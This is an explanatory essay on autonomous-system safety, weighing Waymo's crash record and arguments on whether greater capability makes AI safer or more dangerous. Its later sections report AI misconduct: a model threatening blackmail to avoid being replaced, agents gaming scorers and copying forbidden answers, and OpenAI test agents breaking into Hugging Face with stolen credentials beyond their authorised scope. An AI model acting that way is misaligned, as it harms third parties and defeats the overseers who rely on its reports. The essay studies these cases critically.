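# How safety, validation and responsibility change as autonomous systems gain capability

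## Autonomous systems, capability and the three questions

An autonomous system is a machine or software agent that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless taxis, robot vacuum cleaners, crewless ships and programs that write software or search the web on someone's behalf. Engineers usually distinguish autonomous systems from automated ones. Ebert and Weyrich (2019) explain in *Validation of Autonomous Systems* that an automated machine executes a sequence that an engineer worked out in advance, while an autonomous one works out its own course of action towards a goal. The boundary is blurry. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that a mobile robot may find its own path to a destination that a remote controller has chosen.

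As autonomous systems improve, three questions recur. Does greater capability make them safer or more dangerous? Why does it become harder to show that they are safe as they approach human performance? And who should answer for their failures? Engineers, statisticians, lawyers and philosophers work on different parts of these questions, and they do not always mean the same things by "autonomy", "safe" or "responsible".

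The newest autonomous systems are AI agents, which run on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) and pursue a goal by using software tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of the term, even among the companies that sell agents. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. A program that calls one tool on request and a program that works through a long job alone can both be called agents, so a test result for "an agent" means little unless the reader knows which kind was tested.

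### Capability and autonomy

Capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can complete. People who ask whether more "intelligent" machines are safer usually mean more capable ones. Autonomy is how much a system may do without human approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. An agent that scores well on hard benchmarks but must consult its user before every action has a lot of capability and very little autonomy. A basic robot vacuum cleaner has a lot of autonomy because it works unsupervised, though it can do almost nothing except cross a room and avoid the furniture.

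Users also change how much autonomy an agent has. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, some with its coding agent. Experienced users increasingly approved actions automatically, and in the longest sessions they let the agent run for more than forty minutes. They also interrupted more often when something looked odd, so they were still paying attention.

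Autonomy and capability are not perfectly separate. Feng and colleagues propose to measure an agent's autonomy by running it alone, then adding human help in stages until it reaches a set pass rate. The amount of help it needed determines its autonomy level. This seems to measure what the agent can do unaided at least as much as what anyone has permitted it to do. The distinction is still useful for thinking about accidents, because an owner can withdraw a permission in a minute without changing the agent's capability.

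One common measure of an AI agent's capability is its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, usually reports time horizons at a 50% success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure is best treated as a lower bound.

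A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, not by how long the machine runs, so METR's 16 hours isn't comparable to the forty minutes in Anthropic's study. At a 50% horizon, a system fails half of its attempts at tasks of that length. Reliability is how consistently a system completes the tasks it is able to complete, and it can lag even as capability increases greatly.

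### Where the human stops being the driver

Road vehicles have the best-known scale of autonomy. SAE International's standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines six levels. At Level 0 the car offers at most warnings and momentary interventions such as emergency braking. A Level 1 feature gives continuous help with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature with both, while the person keeps watching the road. At Level 3 the system drives, but someone must be ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4 it drives within a limited area or set of conditions and must bring itself to safety if something fails, and at Level 5 it drives everywhere. The human stops being the driver between Level 2 and Level 3, because from Level 3 the person no longer has to watch the road while the system is driving. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee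 behind the standard, called this "a very bright line" in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) and dismissed the marketing term "Level 2-Plus".

These levels describe who does which job, not how well they do it. A driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver, and is neglecting it. Likewise, a Level 4 taxi could drive worse than an attentive person in a Level 2 car, and crash data are needed to determine whether Waymo's driverless taxis drive better than people. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, describes a developer's claim to a level as a promise to the public about what the feature can do. The human with the job does not have to sit in the car. In Wendling's example, a driverless vehicle gets stuck behind a double-parked one. If someone in a control room steers it past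 with a joystick, that person is driving and the vehicle counts as Level 3. If the same person only sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself, it counts as Level 4.

Feng and colleagues built a comparable scale for AI agents, with five levels named after the user's role. Their running example is a request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An *operator* (Level 1) plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on demand. A *collaborator* splits the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A *consultant* gives preferences and feedback on work that the agent plans and carries out. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a password or a signature on something consequential. An *observer* (Level 5) can only read the activity log and press an emergency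 off-switch.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts this scale and places it in the same tradition as the driving levels. That tradition began with a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. However, the agent levels do not match the driving levels number for number. The agent scale comes closest to a sharp boundary between collaborator and consultant, where the user may lose the means to take over directly. The driving levels also specify who handles a failure, the person at Level 3 and the vehicle at Level 4. An agent at the top of the agent scale keeps trying ways around an obstacle and has no clear equivalent of pulling over to the side of the road.

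### Expected harm

Whether a system is "safe" depends partly on how often it fails and partly on what happens when it does. A simple formula keeps the parts separate:

expected harm = number of tasks × failure rate × severity

Severity here means the average harm a failure causes. Suppose a system handles a million tasks a year, fails at one in 10,000, and each failure costs $500. That is 100 failures and $50,000 of expected harm a year. Now suppose a more capable successor fails at only one in 100,000. Its owners trust it more, so they give it five million tasks a year, including more delicate ones, which raises the average cost of a failure to $2,000. The number of failures falls by half to 50, but the expected harm doubles to $100,000.

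Capability can change all three terms. It can lower the failure rate on each task. It can raise the number of tasks, because people delegate more to a system that works, and it can raise severity if they also give the system higher-stakes tasks or wider access. It could also lower severity if a better system detects its own mistakes early and limits the damage. The total falls only when the failure rate drops by a larger factor than the product of the other two terms rises. The formula doesn't determine how often that happens.

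The usual standard of comparison is the human benchmark, the failure rate of people doing the same task in the same conditions. Even if systems beat that benchmark on every task, total losses can still rise if the number of tasks grows fast enough. An average also does not show how losses are distributed. A thousand failures that cost $1,000 each and a single failure that costs $1 million contribute the same amount, although few people would regard them as the same problem.

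### Failures of competence and failures of aim

Ebert and Weyrich mention an automated car that mistook a white truck for a white cloud, and another that overlooked pedestrians. These are failures of competence, in which the system could not do the task. In a failure of aim, the system does something well, but it is not what people wanted. "Aim" here means the result that the behaviour is good at producing, and does not imply that the system has a mind.

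A system that lacks competence and one that competently does the wrong thing can look identical from outside. Fisher and colleagues imagine a car that breaks the speed limit. Its software may have the wrong limit for that road, which is a failure of competence. Or it may have the right limit but calculate that speeding is the best or only way to avoid a crash. Whether the second case is a failure depends on what people wanted from the car. Fisher and colleagues note that German law at the time forbade speeding even in life-threatening situations, and by that standard the car competently did something it should not have done.

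A more ordinary example is AI agents that are capable enough to find shortcuts that raise their benchmark scores. Lassiter and Bent, citing work by Kapoor and colleagues, report that agents often exploit such shortcuts and that evaluations seldom detect or penalise this.

Some accidents can be classified in more than one way. Ebert and Weyrich describe a car that kept going after its driver had a heart attack, and killed a mother and child while avoiding a tree. This could be classed as a failure to recognise people in the car's path, or as a success at avoiding an obstacle that everyone would have preferred it to hit. The classification matters because the remedies differ. Better perception helps when a system fails to recognise what is in front of it, but not when it competently pursues the wrong result.

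### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a system meets its written specification. Validation gathers evidence that the system is acceptably safe in the conditions where people will use it. If a specification requires only that a car brake for every vehicle its software detects, the car could pass verification and still hit a truck that the software misclassified as a cloud.

According to Ebert and Weyrich, that gap is common because engineers typically leave safety and security requirements implicit. Even explicit rules are hard to check mechanically. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could yet turn the written standards into formal specifications that software tools could verify, and that most standards contained little about autonomy or uncertainty.

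Validation is also difficult. Simulation is cheap and repeatable, but it covers only scenarios that somebody already knows about. Driving on real roads comes closest to the conditions of use, but it produces huge amounts of data (about 100 gigabytes per kilometre from a single stereo camera), most of the situations are repetitive, and the test's coverage remains unclear. Ebert and Weyrich wanted methods that could meet the demanding requirement of anticipating fatal traffic situations that nobody has yet encountered.

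Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, further complicates the testing of AI agents because it may change how the model behaves. Where testing alone cannot establish whether a system is safe enough, a developer may offer a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Because the argument depends on that use, a safety case for one setting does not automatically apply to another.

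### Four senses of responsibility

"Who was responsible?" can mean four different things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and applies it to an imaginary collision at sea.

A remote operator on shore is controlling a crewless cargo ship. The operator sees that it is heading for a crewed vessel, but the connection drops before the operator can send a command. The ship switches to autonomous operation. Its collision-avoidance system relies partly on cameras, and heavy rain and salt-crusted lenses prevent it from detecting the other vessel. The other crew expect the ship to give way, as the rules of the sea require. When they see that it won't, it is too late to turn, and several of them die.

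*Causal responsibility* is the widest sense of responsibility. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. The lost connection, the neglected lenses, the missed detection and the command that the operator never sent all meet this definition. Machines can be causes too, and being a cause does not by itself imply blame.

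*Role responsibility* concerns the tasks and duties of a position. The developer, who builds the system, ought to have considered salt water when designing cameras for a ship. The deployer, who puts the system into service (here the ship's owner), ought to have had the cameras inspected and cleaned. The remote operator, who comes closest to being the user (the person who gives the system its tasks), had a duty to follow the collision regulations. Porter and colleagues add that a role must be clear and feasible before it is fair to impose on anyone. They doubt, for example, that a person can safely take back control of an autonomous vehicle in under ten seconds.

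*Legal liability* is exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation. In a negligence claim, the families would have to show that someone owed the victims a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the deaths. Strict liability requires compensation for harm without proof that anyone was careless, so a strict liability claim would not depend on how carefully the owner had looked after the lenses.

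*Moral responsibility* requires more than causation. The person must have acted voluntarily and been able to foresee the consequences. To be blamed, they must also have fallen short of some duty or standard of care. The operator seems innocent, since they did not choose to lose the connection, unless they could have raised an alarm and failed to do so. The people in charge of maintenance are harder to excuse, although it matters whether they were careless or under heavy pressure to save time and money. Porter and colleagues rule out the collision-avoidance system because they take the standard view that AI systems are neither moral agents nor legal persons.

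### What nobody foresaw

This case is easy because anyone who designs cameras for ships can be expected to think of salt. A tester could have sprayed the lenses with brine, and a court could reasonably ask why nobody did. Suppose instead that the lenses were clean, and the system missed the other vessel because of an interaction no engineer had imagined between the rain, the colour of the hull and a recent software update. Testers would have included that combination only by luck. The people involved would also have an excuse, because moral responsibility requires foresight, and it is difficult to call someone careless for not guarding against something no reasonable person would have thought of. The law might still make somebody pay damages, but philosophers call this sort of case a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems unfair to hold anyone morally responsible.

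A more capable system, which can do more kinds of tasks in more places, will meet more situations that its makers never listed, though it may also handle more of them well. Situations that nobody can foresee are hard to test for, and it is difficult to blame anyone for what happens in them.

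## The view that more capable systems are safer

People who think more capable systems are safer usually argue from the causes of ordinary accidents. A driver glances at a phone and fails to see a cyclist, misjudges a gap in oncoming traffic, or brakes half a second late. These are failures to perceive, predict or react, and a system that does all three better should have fewer of them. The Washington Traffic Safety Commission names driver error as the critical reason for about 94% of US crashes, and says the need to eliminate such errors is the chief motivation for driverless cars.

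A perfect driver would not necessarily prevent 94% of crashes. The critical reason is only the last thing that went wrong, and a wet road or a badly designed junction may have contributed. Other people can also crash into a perfect driver. So if the argument is right, driverless cars should cause almost no crashes, while crashes in which someone else hits them should fall much less. Driverless cars are the best available test because they have driven hundreds of millions of miles alongside people whose crashes the police already record.

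### The IIHS study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US car insurers. Their main difficulty was that companies report more of their crashes than human drivers do. Until 2025, federal rules made companies report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside entering a parking lot, whereas people fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police.

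The researchers therefore narrowed the company reports to incidents a person would have reported. They took the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, merged 1,692 records into 977 incidents, and dropped about a quarter of these because they happened off public roads, a human was driving, or there was no actual crash. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and asked of each whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the other cases by discussion. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver. They counted every "maybe" as a "yes", which made the comparison less favorable to Waymo.

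The human crash rate comes from police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways because driverless Waymos did not use them. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, while human drivers had 4.06 per million over about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, at 0.28 per million miles against 1.49. This figure is based on only 14 Waymo crashes, and in seven more it was unclear from the reports whether anyone was hurt. Even if all seven caused injuries, Waymo's rate would be about 72% lower.

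| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin result is almost meaningless because it rests on only two Waymo crashes. Human drivers would have averaged 1.9 over the same distance. With one fewer crash, Waymo would have come out 48% better than human drivers instead of 3% worse.

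Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that Waymo's smaller advantage in San Francisco might come from inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable, and the researchers' own figures make this plausible. Human drivers in San Francisco have injury crashes about as often as those in Phoenix (1.27 and 1.33 per million miles), but only about half as many crashes overall. Arizona's lower damage threshold for reporting explains some of this difference, but Los Angeles has the same threshold as San Francisco and a much higher crash rate. Police around San Francisco probably record fewer minor crashes. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than that of human drivers.

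The types of crash also fit the argument. Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymos only 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers, and that difference could be due to chance. Waymo's researchers found a similar split when they reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Their software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

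### Building the human benchmark

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. It had roughly three crashes of that last kind, when about 58 would be expected of human drivers. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because it has not driven enough miles to establish one. In Austin, where it has driven 21 million miles, it reports 84% fewer injury crashes.

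Waymo builds its human benchmark from police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven, keeping only passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where it operates. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The second rate is the one to compare with a single company's fleet. The national rate for 2022 was 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

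Waymo then adjusts for location. Crashes are more common in dense districts, so it weights the human crash rate in each area by how much its taxis drive there. Finally, it corrects for unreported crashes. Federal researchers estimate that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. That means there are about 100 injury crashes for every 68 that police record, so the correction raises the human injury rate by about 47%. Without it, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not suit every city. It doesn't apply this correction to serious injuries or airbag deployments.

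To account for unreported human crashes, IIHS removes minor crashes from Waymo's record, while Waymo adds missing crashes to the human record. They find nearly the same reduction in injury crashes (81% and 82%), which is reassuring, but their benchmarks are very different. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the IIHS figure of 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap. Geography probably explains much of the rest, because the IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo gives most weight to the streets where its taxis are busiest.

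In a rough check, Waymo's own San Francisco rate of 0.67 is still 47% below the lower IIHS benchmark of 1.27. This comparison disadvantages Waymo, since its rate includes every alleged injury and the benchmark includes only injuries that the police recorded. Waymo seems to have an advantage whichever benchmark is used, though the size of that advantage depends heavily on the choice.

### Objections to the driving record

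The benchmark includes drunk, sleepy and distracted drivers. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, acknowledges in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that human drivers "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention". Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. This is a good answer if the question is whether replacing average drivers would reduce crashes. It is less helpful to a careful driver deciding whether to take a taxi home, for whom the advantage is smaller by an unknown amount. (If that driver has been drinking, the advantage is larger.)

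Human drivers also have older cars on average, with fewer safety features, but this seems to matter less. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re analyzed insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

A third objection is that Waymo drives in easy conditions. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the taxis travel only on pre-mapped urban roads. None of the cities gets much snow, and both comparisons exclude freeways. In the IIHS study, nearly half of the Waymo crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. About a quarter of the human records lack a speed limit, however. Waymo may drive more on slow streets, but nobody has the mileage data to correct for this. The objection limits the claim to places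 like those where Waymo has driven.

Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, the taxi was empty. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes did. That suggests empty seats explain only a small part of the reduction.

Teoh and colleagues also warn that robotaxis could cancel some of their benefit by adding traffic. Expected harm depends on both the failure rate, which falls, and the number of tasks, which rises. Waymo replies that it would have to increase total mileage by over 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, but this calculation isn't quite right. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, Waymo could drive about five and a half miles for every human-driven mile it replaces before injury crashes rose. But a taxi ride that replaces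 a walk or a train journey replaces no human driving, so it adds some risk from the first mile.

Averages can also hide particular defects. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, discusses one on his blog, Safe Autonomy. In 2024 Waymo issued a recall after one of its cars drove into a utility pole while pulling over in an alley. The software had assigned utility poles a "low damage score". Koopman asked why peer review, simulation and road testing had not caught the defect before the crash. One damaged pole barely changes a crash rate over millions of miles, so the average would have looked just as good with the defect as without it. Few human drivers would make this mistake. A machine that avoids human errors can still introduce new ones, and a favourable average shows only that the new errors have so far done less harm than the old ones.

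The evidence also comes from a single company, Waymo. Its former competitor Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that met the IIHS standard before it stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate, so the IIHS results don't show whether Cruise's cars were safer than human drivers.

To conclude that systems become safer as they become more capable, we would want to see the crash rate fall as the software improves, not just evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than people. In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but there were only 16 crashes in 2023, so this could be chance. Waymo's cumulative reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers was 82% at about 170 million miles (in a Waymo update), at 220 million (Waymo, 2026) and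 at 271 million. The reduction in serious crashes rose slightly, from 92% to 94% to 95%. A defender of the view could fairly say that Waymo was expanding into new areas throughout, and that keeping the rate steady on unfamiliar streets takes improvement. I think that is plausible, but the published figures don't separate the effect of better software from the effect of expansion.

### The parallel claim for language models

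Driving mostly tests competence. It is harder to tell whether more capable systems are also less likely to pursue the wrong goal. Some argue that they are, because working out what people want is itself a capability. On this view, a strong model does what the person meant, while a weak one follows the instruction too literally. Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur who founded the XPRIZE competitions, makes this case in Metatrends' *Why Smarter AI May Mean Safer AI*.

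His main example is an experiment in which Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company that was about to replace it. In 96% of trials, the model threatened to reveal an engineer's affair. According to Diamandis, training on examples of a model declining to blackmail only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Anthropic then trained on documents that explained the principles behind good behaviour, along with stories about AI characters who acted on them. This cut misbehaviour by more than a factor of three, even in scenarios unlike the stories, and each new Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the blackmail test. Diamandis concludes that principles, unlike rules, generalise, and that only a sufficiently intelligent model can use them.

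The experiment, as Diamandis describes it, supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. It compares two kinds of training rather than a more capable model with a less capable one, and he concedes that Claude did not become safe through scale alone. A score of zero is also ambiguous if a model recognises that it is being tested.

His evidence about scale comes from a study of 75 language models, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), which he says appeared in the journal *Royal Society Open Science*. The study uses dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should save when it can't save everyone. The dilemmas vary nine factors, including the people's ages, how many there are, and whether they are crossing legally.

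For each factor, the study measures how much a change (from young to elderly, say) alters the probability that the model chooses to save someone, with everything else held constant. This gives nine numbers for each model and nine for the human participants. The distance between a model and people is the square root of the sum of the squared differences:

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here m stands for the model's numbers and h for the human ones. The models ranged from 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size). Distance fell as size S rose, following a power law:

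D ∝ S^(−0.10)

The exponent is small, so a model ten times larger is about 21% closer to the human average, and halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times larger. Size explains about half of the variation between models, and larger models differed less from one another. Models that reason at length before answering were closer to people, especially among smaller models. After accounting for size, newer models were no closer than older ones. The sizes of the proprietary models are estimates, because their developers don't disclose them.

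Diamandis presents an earlier comparison of 52 models (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) as an independent replication, but Kazuhiro Takemoto worked on both studies and both use the Moral Machine. Results from MoReBench, a benchmark that grades a model's moral reasoning as well as its answer, are less encouraging. Scale AI, which helped create the benchmark, found that the largest models in a family did not consistently beat mid-sized ones. *Language Model Moral Competence*, by MINT Lab, a philosophy group at the Australian National University, reports that models met 77.5% of the benchmark's criteria for avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those for logical reasoning. The lab suspects that larger models have become better at rationalising their answers, not at understanding moral questions.

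### Judgement and conduct

Even a perfect score on the Moral Machine would mean only that a model's choices matched an average of what people, mostly in Western countries, said they would choose. Two of the nine factors are social status and body size. A model gets closer to the human average by giving these the same weight as the participants did, but it isn't obvious that a car should give them any weight. According to the study, nobody has yet shown that a smaller distance from the human average means better moral judgement in practice.

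There is a larger gap between judging and acting. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. In the Moral Machine, a model only picks one of two described outcomes. It has no task to finish, no tools, and no shortcut that would help it succeed at someone else's expense. Just as a person can do well in an ethics exam and still act unethically, a model could choose the approved outcome every time and still, when working as an agent, take actions that contradict its own answers.

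People seem prone to overlook this gap. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports that people infer moral motivation from a machine's intelligence, which may make the view seem better supported than it is. The evidence from driving is stronger because it is based on what the cars did on the road, regardless of what their software would have chosen in a dilemma. A comparable record for language models would count harmful actions per task and compare them with those of people doing the same work. The agent incidents of 2026 are evidence about such conduct, unlike scores on moral dilemmas.

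## The view that more capable systems are more dangerous

People who hold this view can accept everything in Waymo's crash record. They worry about failures of aim, in which a system competently does something nobody wanted, and they argue that capability makes these failures worse. They reason that a more capable system can find more ways to reach a goal, including some that its makers did not foresee and would have forbidden. It can also carry these out, where a weaker system would get stuck. And because it is useful, people give it more access, so the forbidden methods can do more damage.

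Driving is a poor test of this argument because a taxi can only steer, accelerate and brake. Even a very capable driving program has few ways to reach an address, while a program that can write code and use the internet has far more ways to carry out a task.

The first and third steps follow almost directly from what capability means. The fourth fits the behavior of experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent, who increasingly approved its actions automatically. The second step needs an argument for why the extra ways would include forbidden ones.

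### Stronger optimisation of imperfect goals

The usual reason given is that nobody states a goal perfectly. Developers give a system a score to raise as a stand-in for what they want. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) cites an old example from a boat-racing game, in which an agent learned to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

A mistake in a scoring system may do no harm until an agent is skilful enough to exploit it. Suppose a boat earns 20 points from targets along a race course if it drives to the finish, but it can instead circle in a side lagoon where the targets keep reappearing. A clumsy agent that circles there keeps hitting the bank and earns 10 points before time runs out, while a skilful one earns 50. The clumsy agent therefore scores highest by finishing the race, as the designer wanted, while the skilful agent scores highest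 by never finishing. A designer who tested only clumsy agents would conclude that the scoring worked.

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a more general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world, but the machine's stated goal includes only some of them. Under assumptions that include limited resources, a machine that keeps increasing its score on the stated goal eventually leaves the person worse off than at the start, with no limit to how much worse. The theorem assumes that the goal stays fixed and the machine keeps pursuing it. In practice, people can watch the machine, stop it and correct the goal, so the outcome depends heavily on whether they notice the problem in time.

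A capable model's understanding of what people meant, which the previous section's optimists would point to, helps only if training rewards the model for acting on it. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, raised the possibility of an "integrity issue" in its written reasoning, and copied it anyway. The agent seems to have had some grasp of what its testers wanted, but the copy earned a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future.

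OpenAI says that most such shortcuts are simple, like looking up an answer on a public website, but that they have become more complex as its models have become more capable. It gives no figures for this trend across models, but it reports that one kind of shortcut, probing the surrounding computer systems, became more common during a training run for the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

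### Does unpredictability grow with intelligence?

If makers could foresee what a system would do, they could forbid the bad options in advance. A formal argument claims that this must get harder as systems become more intelligent. It borrows its terms from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The value of being in a situation s is the reward the agent expects to collect from there on:

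v(s) = E[R + γ·v(s′)]

Here R is the next reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over all possible outcomes. The agent chooses the course of action with the highest value. To calculate that value, it needs a model of how the world will respond to its actions.

To predict the agent's choice, an observer therefore has to reproduce the agent's model, or at least its results. A more intelligent agent has a better model, which is harder to reproduce, and a less intelligent observer's model cannot accurately predict what the agent's model will produce. By this argument, predicting a sufficiently intelligent agent is impossible. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has a similar but shorter proof, in which anyone who could predict every decision of a superior intelligence could make those decisions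 too, and so would be just as intelligent.

The difficulty of predicting a more capable system's actions is weaker evidence of danger than it seems, because safety depends mostly on predicting results and limits. A club chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's next move, but can confidently predict that the grandmaster will win and that the bishops will stay on their diagonals. The bishops stay there because the players or an arbiter enforce the rules, however, so unpredictability is more of a concern when a system can get around whatever enforces its limits.

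The argument also treats intelligence as a single quantity, which ignores the possibility that an observer with a worse model of the world than the agent's may still know the agent well from studying only the agent. Developers can run the same system thousands of times and count what it does without understanding why it does it. This method works best for situations they have thought to try.

Greater capability can make behaviour easier to predict. Anyone who knows the answer to a sum can predict what a good calculator will show, but not what a broken one will. A good driver is also easier to predict than a bad one, because a good driver stays in the lane. Unpredictability is likely to grow with capability mainly in open-ended tasks, where there are many good solutions and people know only a few of them.

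In the equation, the reward R expresses what the agent is after, while v estimates how well it will do. Some people confuse the two when they extend the argument from actions to goals, saying that because an agent's values depend on its model of the world, its goals must also become harder to predict. We know that a chess engine is playing to win even when we can't reproduce its assessment of a difficult position in our heads. A language model's goal is harder to know, because training may instil a different goal from the one its developers intended. That can happen at any level of intelligence. The equation does not show that it becomes more likely as intelligence grows, although the boat race suggests that it does more harm.

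### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two models took part, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The test gives each agent a program with a security flaw and tells it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. For the test, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use, to measure what the models could do without them.

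OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. That is more than the 22% of tasks that were unsolved, perhaps because OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it. Agents rarely gave up on a task, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to look for a way around it.

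In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened from the transcripts of about 1,300 agents and a large archive of messages. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some also got internet access, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers ran on the internal model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved.

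Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online. The agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of setting up the board, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 mentioned an interest in the scorer. It was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 were mainly after solutions or other agents' records. These counts are rough because an AI model classified the agents and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully.

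The agents broke into another company's computers to satisfy a rule they had read in a paper. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not enforce that rule, so they could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

Fortune (2026) reports that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report on the incident, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The transcripts support Carreira's description of caution better than the claim that the AI didn't know. Many agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and one noted that the user had authorised only the target server. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board still joined the attack. A few refused, and one wrote that the activity was malicious and that it should stay away. Another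 agent kept using stolen credentials but decided against rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines.

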